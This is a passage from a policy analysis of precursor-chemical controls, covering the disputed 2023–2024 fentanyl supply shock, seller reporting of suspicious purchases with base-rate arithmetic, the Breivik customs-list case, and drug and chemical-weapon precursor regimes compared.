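A ban of this kind suits amphetamine better than fentanyl. INCB marks all the stimulant precursors listed since 2014 as having no known lawful use, but it marks only one of the seven fentanyl precursors, 1-boc-4-AP, that way. For the other six, governments still have to tell lawful orders from illegal ones. A ban also works only if customs officers recognize the chemical, which is difficult when the label is false and their equipment has no reference sample.

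### The case for a fentanyl supply shock

American deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone, mostly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024, according to figures Liu (2026) gave the House of Representatives. Few people had expected this. In *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, published in Science, Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) argued that fentanyl had suddenly become scarce. Their co-author Jonathan Caulkins had doubted the similar claim about cocaine.

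The researchers could not observe traffickers' stocks directly, so they looked for signs of scarcity in several kinds of data. *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25 percent at its peak in 2023 to 11 percent by the end of 2024. Seizures in the second half of 2024 were 37 percent lower than in the first half of 2023. Reduced police effort could also explain the fall in seizures, but the researchers thought this unlikely because fentanyl was so prominent in American politics.

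They also counted posts about a "drought" on Reddit, where some drug users discuss what they can buy, and read the posts to check that they concerned fentanyl. Complaints rose in July 2023 and grew more common later that year. Moderators then banned posts about shortages. When they lifted the ban in mid-2024, complaints surged again.

People who post on Reddit are not typical fentanyl users, as the researchers acknowledged. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* adds that lower purity does not mean fewer bags or pills on sale. This bears more on whether "shortage" is the right word than on whether a change in supply could reduce deaths, because if dealers sell as many bags with half the fentanyl in each, users get half as much of the drug.

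Comparing the United States with Canada helps to identify the cause. Most American fentanyl comes from Mexico, while much of Canada's is made domestically, but producers in Mexico and Canada both depend on Chinese chemicals. Opioid deaths, ambulance calls and hospital admissions in Canada all began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. A fight between Mexican cartels or better policing at the American border would not explain the Canadian decline. Caulkins had suggested the same kind of test for cocaine, comparing the United States with Europe.

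Canadian laboratories also found dealers replacing fentanyl with its chemical relatives, which by 2024 had become more common than fentanyl in Canada's illegal opioid supply. This is consistent with a shortage of fentanyl, but Canada's own controls on whole families of chemicals might also have led producers to switch.

### Whether China caused it

Vangelov and colleagues were more cautious about the cause, calling the disruption "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and agreed to act against chemical suppliers. China then arrested about 300 people and moved to restrict some 55 more synthetic substances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). The Chinese embassy told the newspaper that the government shut down 286 companies and removed about 160,000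 advertisements between October 2023 and August 2025.

Deaths had begun to fall months before the summit. Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the study, suggested that China might have started its crackdown before announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies the drug trade at the Brookings Institution, doubts this. Relations between the two governments were still tense in mid-2023, and she thinks China would have wanted credit for any action it took.

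In an article for Carnegie India (2026), a former American official who took part in the White House discussions describes months of quiet diplomacy before the summit. The talks make early Chinese action more plausible, but they don't show that China took enforcement action. Nobody has published a list of Chinese raids or closures from the spring of 2023 that would show whether it did.

China did not formally control precursor families until September 2024, when American overdose deaths had been falling for over a year. If China started the decline, it did so by enforcing rules it already had or by informally pressuring companies.

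There is better evidence that Chinese action affected suppliers in 2024. The DEA found that some suppliers had become wary of selling to foreign customers and that Mexican producers were struggling to get key precursors. But an employee of a chemical manufacturer in Hubei province told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company could still sell controlled chemicals to customers abroad, including in Mexico, and that "it's not much trouble to do that". The employee also said that some firms had left the business since 2023.

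Cooperation between the United States and China has also depended on their wider relationship. In 2025 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on China over fentanyl, and China retaliated. On 30 October Trump and Xi agreed that China would restrict more exports in return for lower tariffs, according to War on the Rocks. Another trade dispute could end such an arrangement.

### The regional evidence

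A second objection is that overdose deaths did not start falling at the same time in every state. *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) reports that deaths peaked in eight states in 2020, in 17 in 2021 and in another 20 before mid-2023. A shortage that began in the summer of 2023 cannot have started the decline in those 45 states.

In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) then repeated the purity analysis by region. They copied the DEA's national purity figures from a published graph and compared them with fentanyl death rates over two periods.

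| Region | Change in death rate, July 2022 to September 2023 (purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8%) | Change in death rate, October 2023 to September 2024 (purity fell from 24.7% to 11.2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Northeast | down 20.3% | down 48.8% |
| Midwest | down 45.4% | down 47.5% |
| South | down 15.1% | down 46.5% |
| West | up 9.0% | down 44.2% |

Deaths fell everywhere except the West in the first period, when they should have risen if purity determined them. The timing doesn't fit either, because purity was still near its peak in September 2023, after the national death rate had started to fall.

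The researchers next removed the part of each series that its own past could predict, and tested whether the unexpected monthly changes in purity matched those in deaths. They found no statistically significant match in any region while purity was rising, but found one in the Northeast and Midwest while it was falling. They suspected that this match was a coincidence, since purity and deaths both declined after the pandemic.

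They showed how easily that can happen by comparing overdose deaths with consumer price inflation, which cannot directly cause an overdose. Before adjustment for trends, the correlation was 0.63, well above the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. The purity correlation is therefore weak evidence by itself. But fentanyl can stop a person's breathing, so even without the correlation there is reason to expect a large fall in the dose to have some effect.

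The purity data are also unrepresentative. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA told its laboratories to concentrate on seizures above 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy, and only 14 percent of the powder samples in 2023 came from the West. This undermines the case that Vangelov and colleagues made from purity. It also weakens the regional test, because unrepresentative figures could fail to match deaths even if the real supply matched them. The test also had only 15 months of data for the first period and 12 for the second.

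The results for the second period are consistent with a sizeable supply effect. In the Northeast, the model associates each percentage point of purity with 0.027 deaths per 100,000 people a month. At that rate, the 13.5-point fall in purity would account for 0.36 of the 1.02 fall in the death rate, or a little over a third. The same calculation for the Midwest gives a similar share. Dasgupta and colleagues would not accept these shares as causal estimates.

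In the second period, deaths fell by almost the same proportion in all four regions. A national shortage would produce this pattern, but a general recovery from the pandemic might too. Dasgupta finds that the decline was fastest in 2024, after the summit, so a supply shock could have sped up a decline that had begun for other reasons.

Dahlen, Lei and colleagues (2026) give a smaller estimate in *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*. Fentanyl's share of drug seizures fell from 28.8 to 23.2 percent, and they associated that change with only 9.2 percent of the fall in opioid deaths. But their model, like the one Dobkin and colleagues used for the pharmacy laws, removes anything that affects the whole country in a given month, so it would largely miss a national supply shock. Counting seizures also misses a fall in purity, because a bag with half as much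 fentanyl still counts as one seizure.

Urine tests avoid most of the problems with drug seizure data. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* (Giangrande and Swartz, 2026) covers 339 people entering a treatment programme in Chicago. Among those who tested positive for fentanyl, concentrations were 54 percent lower in 2024 than in 2023, and 72 percent lower in 2025. Morphine concentrations did not change, so these patients had not cut back on all opioids. They might have chosen to take less fentanyl, but a weaker supply is the simpler explanation. The patients all came from one clinic, and their average age was 57.

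### Rival explanations

In August, Midgette and Reuter (2026) examined whether each of five other possible causes was large and sudden enough to explain why fentanyl deaths halved between June 2023 and August 2025 (*Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*). Reuter also co-wrote the Science paper, so this study was not an independent check on it.

Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, went on sale without prescription in the United States in 2023. An early study found that only about 9 percent of pharmacies stocked it. If bystanders had been saving many more people, ambulance crews should have found more patients who had already received it. The share of such patients rose only from about 16 to 20 percent, and much of the increase seems to reflect better records. Ambulance calls involving naloxone fell by 25 to 30 percent, which points to fewer overdoses rather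 than more rescues. But a bystander's rescue may never lead to an ambulance call, so these figures could understate naloxone's effect.

In January 2023 Congress also made it easier for doctors to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The number of prescribers each month rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients hardly changed.

Midgette and Reuter gave more weight to xylazine, an animal tranquillizer that dealers mix with fentanyl. The share of fentanyl powder samples containing it rose from about 20 percent in early 2022 to almost 40 percent two years later. It can cause severe skin wounds, and in one set of interviews 46 of 52 people said they had responded by using less, taking the drug in another way or stopping. Xylazine also spread from east to west, as the decline in deaths did. Its rise began before any fentanyl shortage in 2023, though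 dealers may have added it to stretch scarce supplies.

More consistent doses in pills from Mexico could also have saved lives, because users are most at risk when one dose is much stronger than the last. Dasgupta has objected that deaths were falling before anyone reported this change, and that most fentanyl in the United States is still powder.

The remaining possibility is that so many people had died that fewer remained at risk. Fentanyl killed about 403,000 Americans between 2015 and 2023, while an official survey estimated that only 816,000 people had used it in the past year. Midgette and Reuter think the survey greatly underestimates the number of users. They also point to New York City, where overdose deaths were already high in 2019 and then doubled in three years.

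Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal make a broader version of this argument, which the Cato Institute summarizes. They see the pandemic years as a temporary rise above a long-term trend, with some of the most vulnerable users dying earlier than they would have otherwise. The return to trend would then look like a sudden improvement.

A general recovery from the pandemic does not easily explain the fall in overdose deaths, because deaths that did not involve fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. If less isolation or better access to treatment had been the main cause, some of those deaths should have fallen too. The change was mostly specific to fentanyl, though it could have been in how people used the drug as well as in how much they could get.

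### Recovery in the West and possible substitutes

The decline has continued, but more slowly. Dasgupta puts overdose deaths from all drugs at 66,937 in the twelve months to April 2026, down 40.5 percent from the peak of 112,418. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that deaths fell 12 percent in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 counties.

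Deaths have risen in several western states since late 2024. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026) examined urine tests from people in addiction treatment across the country. In the West, fentanyl concentrations fell 59 percent between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, then rose 268 percent over the next two years. They are now about 50 percent above their early 2023 level, while concentrations in the other three regions are still 34 to 65 percent below theirs.

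The western market has also moved from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Deaths rose there as the drug became more potent, which supports the idea that supply matters. But producers who can send so much strong powder to one region probably no longer face a severe shortage of precursors. If Chinese controls caused a shortage, its effect in the West lasted little more than a year. A lasting shortage could explain the lower concentrations elsewhere only if traffickers were favouring western buyers.

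Driscoll (2026) notes in *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths* that the decline had already lasted longer than experts expected, because they knew producers still had other chemicals and methods available. The Cato Institute expects suppliers in India, Myanmar and elsewhere to replace Chinese ones. It also warns that producers may switch to nitazenes, which need different precursors, so the seven fentanyl listings would not affect them.

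There is some evidence of such a switch, but it is still small. Canadian authorities found one laboratory pressing nitazene tablets in 2024 and two making relatives of fentanyl. The UN commission placed two more nitazenes under control in 2026. According to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026), 11 countries had reported one of these drugs and 10 had reported the other, with five post-mortem cases across the two. Many laboratories do not test for new opioids, so the true numbers are probably higher.

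American death figures give a better idea of the scale of substitution. The official category for synthetic opioids includes fentanyl, nitazenes and carfentanil, a much stronger relative of fentanyl. Deaths in that category fell by a third in 2024. Undetected nitazenes could make the count too low, but deaths from all drugs also fell, by 24 percent. Through 2024, any rise in deaths from substitutes was much smaller than the fall in deaths from fentanyl.

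## Shops and suppliers as detectors of suspicious purchases

Input controls can also help the authorities identify who is trying to get a dangerous chemical. This helps more against bombers than against drug producers, because a single report from a shop can end a plot, as in the Frankfurt case of 2015. But dangerous buyers are hard to spot because almost everyone who buys the same products is harmless.

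### From a seller's doubt to the police

Under the EU's 2019 regulation, a business or online marketplace that considers a purchase suspicious must report it within 24 hours. This duty covers attempted purchases, so a shop that refuses a suspicious sale must still report it. Sellers must also report a significant theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it.

The report goes to a national contact point, which each country must keep available day and night. The European Commission publishes a list of these contact points. In the Netherlands, the police and the fiscal investigation service run a joint reporting centre, according to blog.cyberwar.nl. The seller describes the transaction and, if possible, identifies the customer. Officials can then compare the report with police records and other sellers' reports, and decide whether anyone should talk to the buyer.

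The regulation lists some warning signs for sellers. A customer may be unable to explain what the product is for, or may want an unusual quantity, strength or combination. Others refuse to show identification or insist on an unusual way of paying, such as a large sum in cash. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Most of the signs emerge in conversation, and the National Academies' *Potential Approaches to Restricting Malicious Actors' Access to Precursor Chemicals* (2018) identifies online sales as a weak point because the seller never meets the buyer and often doesn't know what the product is for.

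The 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when the seller becomes suspicious. An inspector can much more easily prove that a report was late than that a shop assistant should have noticed something.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that customers make a million purchases of a chemical in a year and two of them are malicious. Sellers flag 80 percent of the malicious purchases and only 0.5 percent of the innocent ones. The police then receive on average 1.6 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The chance that any one alarm is true is

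P = m·s / (m·s + n·f)

where m is the number of malicious purchases, s is the share of them that sellers flag, n is the number of innocent purchases, and f is the share of those that sellers flag. Here P is about one in 3,100. The sellers in this example are good at the job, but there are half a million innocent purchases for every malicious one.

The next table changes one part of the example at a time.

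| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 5,000 | 1 in 3,126 |
| Sellers flag every malicious purchase | 2 | 5,000 | 1 in 2,501 |
| Customer checks cut false flags to 0.05% | 1.6 | 500 | 1 in 314 |
| A second, independent check passes on 80% of true alarms and 1% of false ones | 1.3 | 50 | 1 in 40 |
| Only 10,000 innocent purchases remain | 1.6 | 50 | 1 in 32 |

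Ruling out innocent customers helps sellers detect suspicious purchases much more than added vigilance, which barely helps. A seller can often rule out innocent customers by asking for a business registration and what the product will be used for. DNA manufacturers screen their customers for similar reasons.

Combined data can provide the second check. Someone who buys a little from each of four shops looks ordinary to each shop, but not to an official who has all four records. The improvement in the table depends on the two checks being independent. Chemistry hobbyists might fail both for the same innocent reason, which would leave many more false alarms. Each extra check also discards some true alarms.

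The last row shows how denial and detection can support each other. If a licence rule leads most private buyers to switch to a weaker product, an attempt to buy the strong one stands out. This works only if malicious buyers keep trying to get the strong product.

Whether 5,000 false alarms are too many depends on how the police respond to them. Spending two hours on each would occupy about six full-time officials, which a government might be willing to pay for to stop one bombing, but it could not justify searching 5,000 homes.

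### Two plots in the United States

In February 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an order from Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas. According to the FBI's affidavit, he had asked for delivery to a freight company, which returned the package and called the local police. When the supplier questioned him, he claimed a connection to a university and said he wanted the chemical for personal research. He then cancelled the order and tried another company. The FBI arrested him about three weeks after the supplier's report, and in 2012 a court sentenced him to life in prison for attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction.

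If the supplier had refused the order and done nothing more, Aldawsari would have gone to the next seller. He had bought other chemicals for the bomb two months earlier without the FBI noticing, so the plot came to light only because one supplier and one freight company found the same order odd.

In the summer of 2009, Najibullah Zazi, an airport shuttle driver in Colorado, bought large amounts of hydrogen peroxide products from beauty-supply shops near Denver. He planned to bomb the New York subway that September. Shop staff noticed the quantity, but nobody reported him. The shops also serve salons, which buy in bulk. Intelligence agencies found him through an email to an al-Qaeda contact, and the shops' receipts and security video later helped investigators build the case against him.

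By 2018 the FBI was running awareness programmes for sellers of beauty and swimming-pool supplies, according to the National Academies. Two plots suggest that sellers are more likely to notice a bomber when a private customer orders something that private customers rarely want, though two cases are too few to show how often sellers notice.

### The list from Norwegian customs

Anders Behring Breivik, who posed as a farmer to buy fertilizer, killed 77 people in Oslo and on the island of Utøya on 22 July 2011. Norway's Police Security Service (PST) had received his name more than seven months earlier.

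The name came from work connected to Project Global Shield, in which customs services watched trade in 14 explosive precursors. The United States proposed the project, and 86 countries attended its opening meeting in October 2010. According to the finance ministry's letter to parliament, *Svar på spørsmål fra Stortinget, Den særskilte komite* (Finansdepartementet, 2011), members were supposed to report individual exports and supply statistics on imports and exports. Norwegian customs decided on its own to look at individual imports as well.

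Customs officers noticed that a private buyer had imported one of the 14 chemicals from a Polish firm. They searched Norway's currency register for other payments to that firm and found 63 made by 41 people in 2010. Breivik had paid 121.22 kroner, about 15 euros. The register did not show what he had bought.

Customs emailed the list to PST on 3 December 2010. PST looked up the importer the same day but did not check the 41 names. Three of its sections could have taken the case, but none wanted it. The email reached the archive in March, and in May an official closed the file without action. Just after the attacks, PST's head said that the list had arrived in March with 50 to 60 names, according to Naharnet's *Police*. PST's own review, *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), corrected both details.

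The reviewers also worked out what a check would have found. PST's intelligence register listed only one of the 41 people, who was not Breivik. Police records contained 20 of them in December and 22 by the following spring. Thirteen owned guns legally. Three of the entries concerned explosives, including one for a 15-year-old whom the police had charged with setting off a small device. Breivik's entry listed a fine for graffiti, a conviction for drink-driving on a moped, a dropped financial case and permits for two rifles. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten people, not including Breivik, would have deserved a closer look.

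Other data would not have helped much at that point. The currency register held about 3,000 transactions for the 41 people by the end of 2011, and Breivik's 100 did not stand out. A second search after 22 December 2010 would have shown that his company had sent more than 15,000 kroner to a firm in Poland, but again would not have shown what the company had bought. A visit in December might have been too early, because he was still living with his mother in Oslo and had not started making explosives.

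His fertilizer purchase in May 2011 was a better opportunity. PST already visited exporters of sensitive goods and could have asked fertilizer dealers in the same way to report odd customers. The reviewers thought this might have led to a report and then a visit to his farm, but they considered it unrealistic to expect every step to succeed with the staff and priorities of the time.

PST was judging itself, but an independent inquiry reached a similar conclusion about prevention. The 22 July Commission's *Preliminary English Version of Selected Chapters* (2012) found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have averted the attacks, although it found that the service could have become aware of Breivik "with better ways of working and a broader focus". PST's next head complained of "unfounded accusations" in the commission's report, according to NewsInEnglish.no.

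After the attacks, PST contacted 139 people whose purchases it had learned about, 29 of them from the customs list. Twelve caused concern, and the police arrested one of them. Five others were interested in fireworks, and one had imported chemicals to make drugs. Twelve in 139 is far better than one in 3,100, mainly because PST started with customers of a few chemical suppliers instead of the general public, although causing "concern" is a much looser standard than planning an attack.

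### Tracking cold medicine

Pharmacies have tried pooling purchase data on a much larger scale. In many American states, they use the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), an electronic system funded by drug manufacturers. When a customer asks for a pseudoephedrine medicine and shows identification, the system adds up that person's recent purchases at all participating pharmacies and immediately alerts the pharmacist if another sale would exceed the legal limit. Police can also search the records, which was slow and difficult with paper logbooks.

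Electronic tracking largely avoids false alarms because the pharmacist applies a fixed limit instead of judging who looks suspicious. But GAO concluded in 2013 that tracking had helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories found, because organized buyers had adapted. After Mississippi began requiring a prescription, the number of laboratories fell sharply. In this market, making the medicine harder to get seems to have worked better than recording who bought it.

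Laboratory counts may understate how well a tracking system works, because the count could rise at first if police use the records to find laboratories. A fairer test would compare how many laboratories the police found through the records with how many they found in other ways.

Australia's Project STOP works in a similar way. The Pharmacy Guild of Australia, which represents pharmacy owners, launched it in Queensland in 2005 and later extended it to other states. The effect of its records on diversion is hard to separate from that of stricter sales rules introduced in 2006, when Australia moved medicines with pseudoephedrine behind the pharmacy counter and made some of them prescription-only.

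### What sellers know

Shops can report suspicious purchases only if they know which of their products to watch for, and some in Europe did not. Officials in several EU countries and Britain have tested this with "mystery shopping", in which an inspector poses as a customer and tries to buy a regulated product. The National Academies found that European officials used these visits more to teach sellers than to punish them. Some agencies also learned from the visits where their publicity was failing.

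The committee gives no figures on how often sellers passed. Such figures would be the best available estimate of s in the formula above, although an inspector may behave differently from a real attacker. The number of reports is a poor substitute because it can rise when sellers become more alert, when more buyers act suspiciously, or when shops start reporting everyone to protect themselves.

In the United States, voluntary programmes reach more than 90 percent of firms in some industries, but mostly those that handle bulk chemicals or supply farms. The committee found much less oversight of ordinary shops and websites. It could not trace how the makers of exploding targets, which people buy for shooting practice, got their ammonium nitrate, because none of the chemical's producers sold it to them.

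### The National Academies' comparison

DHS commissioned the 2018 study, and a committee of 13 National Academies experts carried it out. The committee ranked a ban first for denying access to chemicals and a licence first for providing information. It also compared licences with registers of sales and found that licences did at least as well on every benefit. A register would record more purchases, but the committee preferred fewer records with more detail about each buyer. The base-rate calculation supports that preference, because background on the buyer lets officials dismiss false alarms.

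The register would prevent fewer lawful sales and restrict personal freedom the least, but it would take the most time at the till and probably create the most work for the police.

The committee also considered adding no new restriction and thought that more training, reporting, record-keeping and inspection could bring some of the security benefits of one. It left out warning labels because a label that alerts shop staff to a dangerous product could also give customers the idea of misusing it.

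The committee made six recommendations but did not choose between a ban, a licence and a register, and asked DHS to analyse the options in more detail. It wanted policy to cover bombs small enough to carry as well as vehicle bombs, and to deal with several chemicals together, unlike the proposed ammonium nitrate rule. It also called for a focus on retail and online sales, more consistent oversight of exploding targets, and more federal support for voluntary programmes, though CISA has since lost most of its chemical security staff.

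It gave no advice on detecting someone who buys different ingredients from different sellers, although it described this information as potentially important in preventing bombings.

### Privacy and profiling

Nearly all suspicious transaction reports concern people who have done nothing wrong, so it matters how long the authorities keep them. Norway's police security service (PST) may not process information about people solely because of their ethnicity, religion or political beliefs. It may keep an unverified tip for up to four months while it decides whether the tip is relevant. PST concluded that it could have registered Breivik in December 2010 only on this temporary basis. Without new information, it would have had to delete the entry in early April, a month before he bought the fertilizer.

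The 22 July Commission put less blame on the law, saying that PST's rules had allowed it to register the tip. PST's own review also found that some staff overestimated the threshold for registering people. They feared criticism from oversight bodies, which looked for records that PST should not have made but never for records it had failed to make. PST accepted that it could have set up a project on bomb-making materials that would have justified keeping the names longer. But it warned that doing this routinely would mean holding data on many people who had bought legal goods.

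The National Academies warned that shops allowed to refuse suspicious sales might turn away lawful customers out of prejudice. They thought the risk might be greatest with a register, which would involve the most sales and leave more to the seller's judgement.

Even a small minority can account for a large share of the false alarms. Suppose one group makes 5 percent of the million purchases, and sellers flag 5 percent of its innocent purchases but only 0.5 percent of everyone else's. The police would receive about 7,250 false alarms, more than a third of them about that group. Sellers who relied on a stereotype of foreign terrorists would also have had no reason to report Breivik, a Norwegian who said he was a farmer. A fixed limit like the one in pharmacies leaves less room for prejudice, but it requires a record of every buyer.

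## What made input controls last or fail

Reports from shops can expose a bomber, but governments adopt most input controls to make the end product scarcer, and the controls have a mixed record of doing that. In a 2025 review of 26 studies, Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 interventions effective and 23 ineffective.

Both closures of companies that diverted inputs counted as effective, as did 5 of the 10 wholesale rules and 7 of the 25 retail rules. These numbers are too small to show that wholesale rules work more often. Any clear effect also counted as a success. Four of the 14 successes were US state rules on cold medicine, for which the main evidence is a fall in the number of laboratories rather than in drug use.

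The reviewers give three reasons for the failures. Some rules covered chemicals that illegal producers weren't using, such as the 2005 American rule on acetic anhydride mixtures. Others, including most pharmacy rules, affected small producers while large ones kept supplying the market. The rest failed because producers found another source or route, as Czech producers apparently did in neighbouring countries.

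The reviewers say the successful interventions all removed a critical ingredient. This explanation is nearly circular, because the main evidence that an ingredient was critical is that the market suffered without it. A government deciding what to control needs a way to tell beforehand which ingredients are critical.

The effects on methamphetamine typically lasted four months to two years, compared with two to five years for heroin and one to at least seven years for cocaine. The reviewers think methamphetamine producers recover faster because they can more easily change their method, chemicals or location. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on one study of heroin and three of cocaine, and the longest cocaine effect is the one Caulkins doubted. Some effects on methamphetamine also lasted longer than two years. In California, voluntary treatment admissions stayed down for four years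 after the 1997 rule.

The evidence is also narrow. Twenty of the studies are American, 23 concern methamphetamine and none covers fentanyl. The newest intervention dates from 2010, about when designer precursors first appeared. No study measured enforcement, so some of the 23 failures may have been sound rules that nobody enforced. The studies evaluate each law as a whole, so they can't show whether record-keeping, advance notice or the power to stop a shipment produced its effect.

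Twelve of the 26 studies come from James Cunningham's team, which used the same statistical method in all of them. Giommoni found that the team dated Mexico's first controls to November 2005 in two studies but to January 2005 in a third, when Mexico had only decided to tighten controls. The earlier date coincides with a sudden drop in the data. Giommoni saw no proof of manipulation but wants researchers to register their plans in advance, which would stop them from choosing a start date after seeing the results.

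### Six features to check in advance

The reviewers' three reasons and the histories of the individual controls suggest six features that affect how long a control lasts. The most important is how easily producers can replace the input. For example, Afghan insurgents could switch to potassium chlorate, and Mexican methamphetamine producers could switch to P2P. If a good substitute exists, the other features mostly determine how quickly producers adopt it.

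Input controls work better when there are few suppliers, because officials can watch or close a few companies much more easily than thousands. This is why the closures of 1995 and 2007 had some of the largest effects on methamphetamine. But having few suppliers is not enough if one of them, or a customer further down the chain, keeps selling to traffickers.

Lawful use makes an input harder to control because it hides diversion among ordinary sales and gives many people a reason to oppose strict rules. Such opposition led to the American exemption for blister packs.

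A control also needs enough countries to take part, or buyers will go where the rules are looser. It has to reach the producers who cause most of the harm. For drugs, these are usually large producers, who don't buy their ingredients at pharmacies. Finally, officials have to extend the rule to substitutes quickly. After controlling potassium permanganate, the United States took 17 years to control sodium permanganate.

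### Methaqualone

Almost all of these features were favourable for methaqualone, a sleeping pill that American doctors prescribed from the mid-1960s, best known by the brand name Quaalude. By 1981 the DEA ranked its abuse second only to marijuana abuse, according to Frontline's *the quaalude lesson*. The agency estimated that 80 to 90 percent of world production was going to the illegal trade.

Much of the illegal supply came from South America, where pill makers depended on methaqualone powder from factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China. Gene Haislip, then the DEA's third-ranking official, visited the producing countries and persuaded their governments to shut down the trade. "They didn't know what to do. They gave it up," Haislip said of the Colombian traffickers. By 1984 the drug had nearly disappeared from the United States.

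Meanwhile, according to the drug history blog Points, the DEA lowered the quota for lawful production in the United States each year from 1973 and set it at zero in 1981, when the last American manufacturer stopped making the drug.

Methaqualone powder was the drug itself, so it was an input only for the people who pressed it into pills. This probably made controlling it more effective than controlling a precursor would have been. The Colombian traffickers had relied on factories to make the powder, which was the difficult part, and apparently could not make it themselves.

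PBS's *What are Quaaludes* reports that underground laboratories in Mexico went on making the drug and that people in South Africa and India still use it. Diplomacy was only one cause of the American decline. Doctors had also begun to prescribe other sleeping pills, and Congress banned the prescription version. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

Griffin and Spillane (2022), in *Revisiting Methaqualone*, dispute that the control of methaqualone was a regulatory success. They argue that officials concentrated on one drug and gave too little thought to others that could do as much harm or more. If users switched to other sedatives, the drop in methaqualone use overstates the drop in total harm.

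Haislip and his colleagues expected to repeat the result with methamphetamine, because only a few large manufacturers could make ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. Governments can end production of a drug with little harm to patients when more than four fifths of it goes to traffickers. But lawful demand for the main ingredient of popular cold medicines was too high for that, so governments regulated the trade instead, which left traffickers a supply to divert.

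### The cases compared

The table sets the main explosives and drug cases against the six features.

| Case | Substitute | Suppliers | Lawful use | Countries taking part | Producers affected | Time to extend the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland fertilizer ban, 1972 | Supplies from elsewhere | Many | Farming | Ireland joined after ten weeks, Great Britain did not | One organized group | No figure | Unknown; large fertilizer bombs continued into the 1990s |
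| Afghan fertilizer ban, 2010 | Potassium chlorate | Two factories in Pakistan | Farming | Afghanistan alone | Insurgent networks | Chlorate imports already banned | No clear fall in bombings |
| EU limits on peroxide, 2014 | Not public | Many shops | Cleaning, hairdressing | Whole EU, unevenly | Individuals and small cells | Almost 3 years for sulfuric acid | Unknown |
| US wholesale rules on methamphetamine, 1989–1997 | Exempt medicines | Few factories, many distributors | Cold medicine | Mainly the United States | Large | 1 to 6 years | Months to about 4 years |
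| US pharmacy rules, 2004–2006 | Imported methamphetamine | Thousands of shops | Cold medicine | United States alone | Small | Not relevant | Fewer laboratories, little change in use |
| Mexican import controls and ban, 2005–2008 | P2P | Few importers | Cold medicine | Mexico alone | Large | No figure | Supply recovered within about 2 years of the ban |
| US rule on heroin and cocaine chemicals, 1989 | Sodium permanganate, for cocaine | Many | Industry | United States at first | Large | 17 years | 1 to 5 years, cause uncertain |
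| Fentanyl precursors, from 2017 | Many | Many | Some, for most of them | Most countries | Large | About 16 months | Disputed |
| Methaqualone, early 1980s | None for Colombian traffickers | Few factories | Small share of output | The main producing countries | Large | Not needed | Lasting in the United States |

Methaqualone is the only case with a lasting fall in supply and the only one with a favourable entry in nearly every column. This is consistent with the list of features but can't show which mattered most, because they occurred together. The list comes from these same cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

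Comparing the rows rules out some simple explanations. Having few suppliers was not enough to make the Afghan ban work. Wide participation has not stopped fentanyl producers from switching to other chemicals. The American pharmacy rules largely closed small methamphetamine producers for good, but the drug did not become scarce.

The entries for bombings say less than those for drugs, because a control whose effect is unknown may still have worked well.

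### Chemical weapon precursors

Governments also control the chemicals that go into nerve agents and mustard gas. Countries coordinate their export licences through the Australia Group, an informal body that began in 1985 with 15 countries and now has 42, plus the EU. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since April 1997, bans the weapons and lists the most important chemicals in three schedules. States must collect data on listed chemicals, and inspectors check that industrial plants are not diverting them.

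The controls began because of Iraq, which used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a report by the UN inspection commission for Iraq, counts more than 200 foreign suppliers to the country's chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq got about 95 percent of its chemical weapon precursors from abroad. Until the mid-1980s no international rules restricted these exports.

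After UN investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war in 1984, several countries began to require export licences. Iraq later acknowledged that these measures had significantly affected its programmes. By the late 1980s it was short of precursors and equipment, and it failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant.

Iraq adapted much as drug producers do, by buying through middlemen, turning to countries with weak controls and stockpiling what it could. UNMOVIC found that it obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors through such channels, at a much higher cost. The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* reports that Iraq declared using 2,540 tons of mustard gas, tabun and sarin between 1983 and 1988. The controls came too late to prevent that use, and a government with oil revenue could absorb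 the extra cost.

Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, concluded that trafficking had continued despite significant improvements in export controls, and that its methods had not fundamentally changed. He studied two middlemen from the 1980s, one who supplied Iraq and one who supplied Iran.

But large purchases leave records. UN inspectors used suppliers' data to identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. Similar data on its biological purchases helped them press Iraq to disclose parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995.

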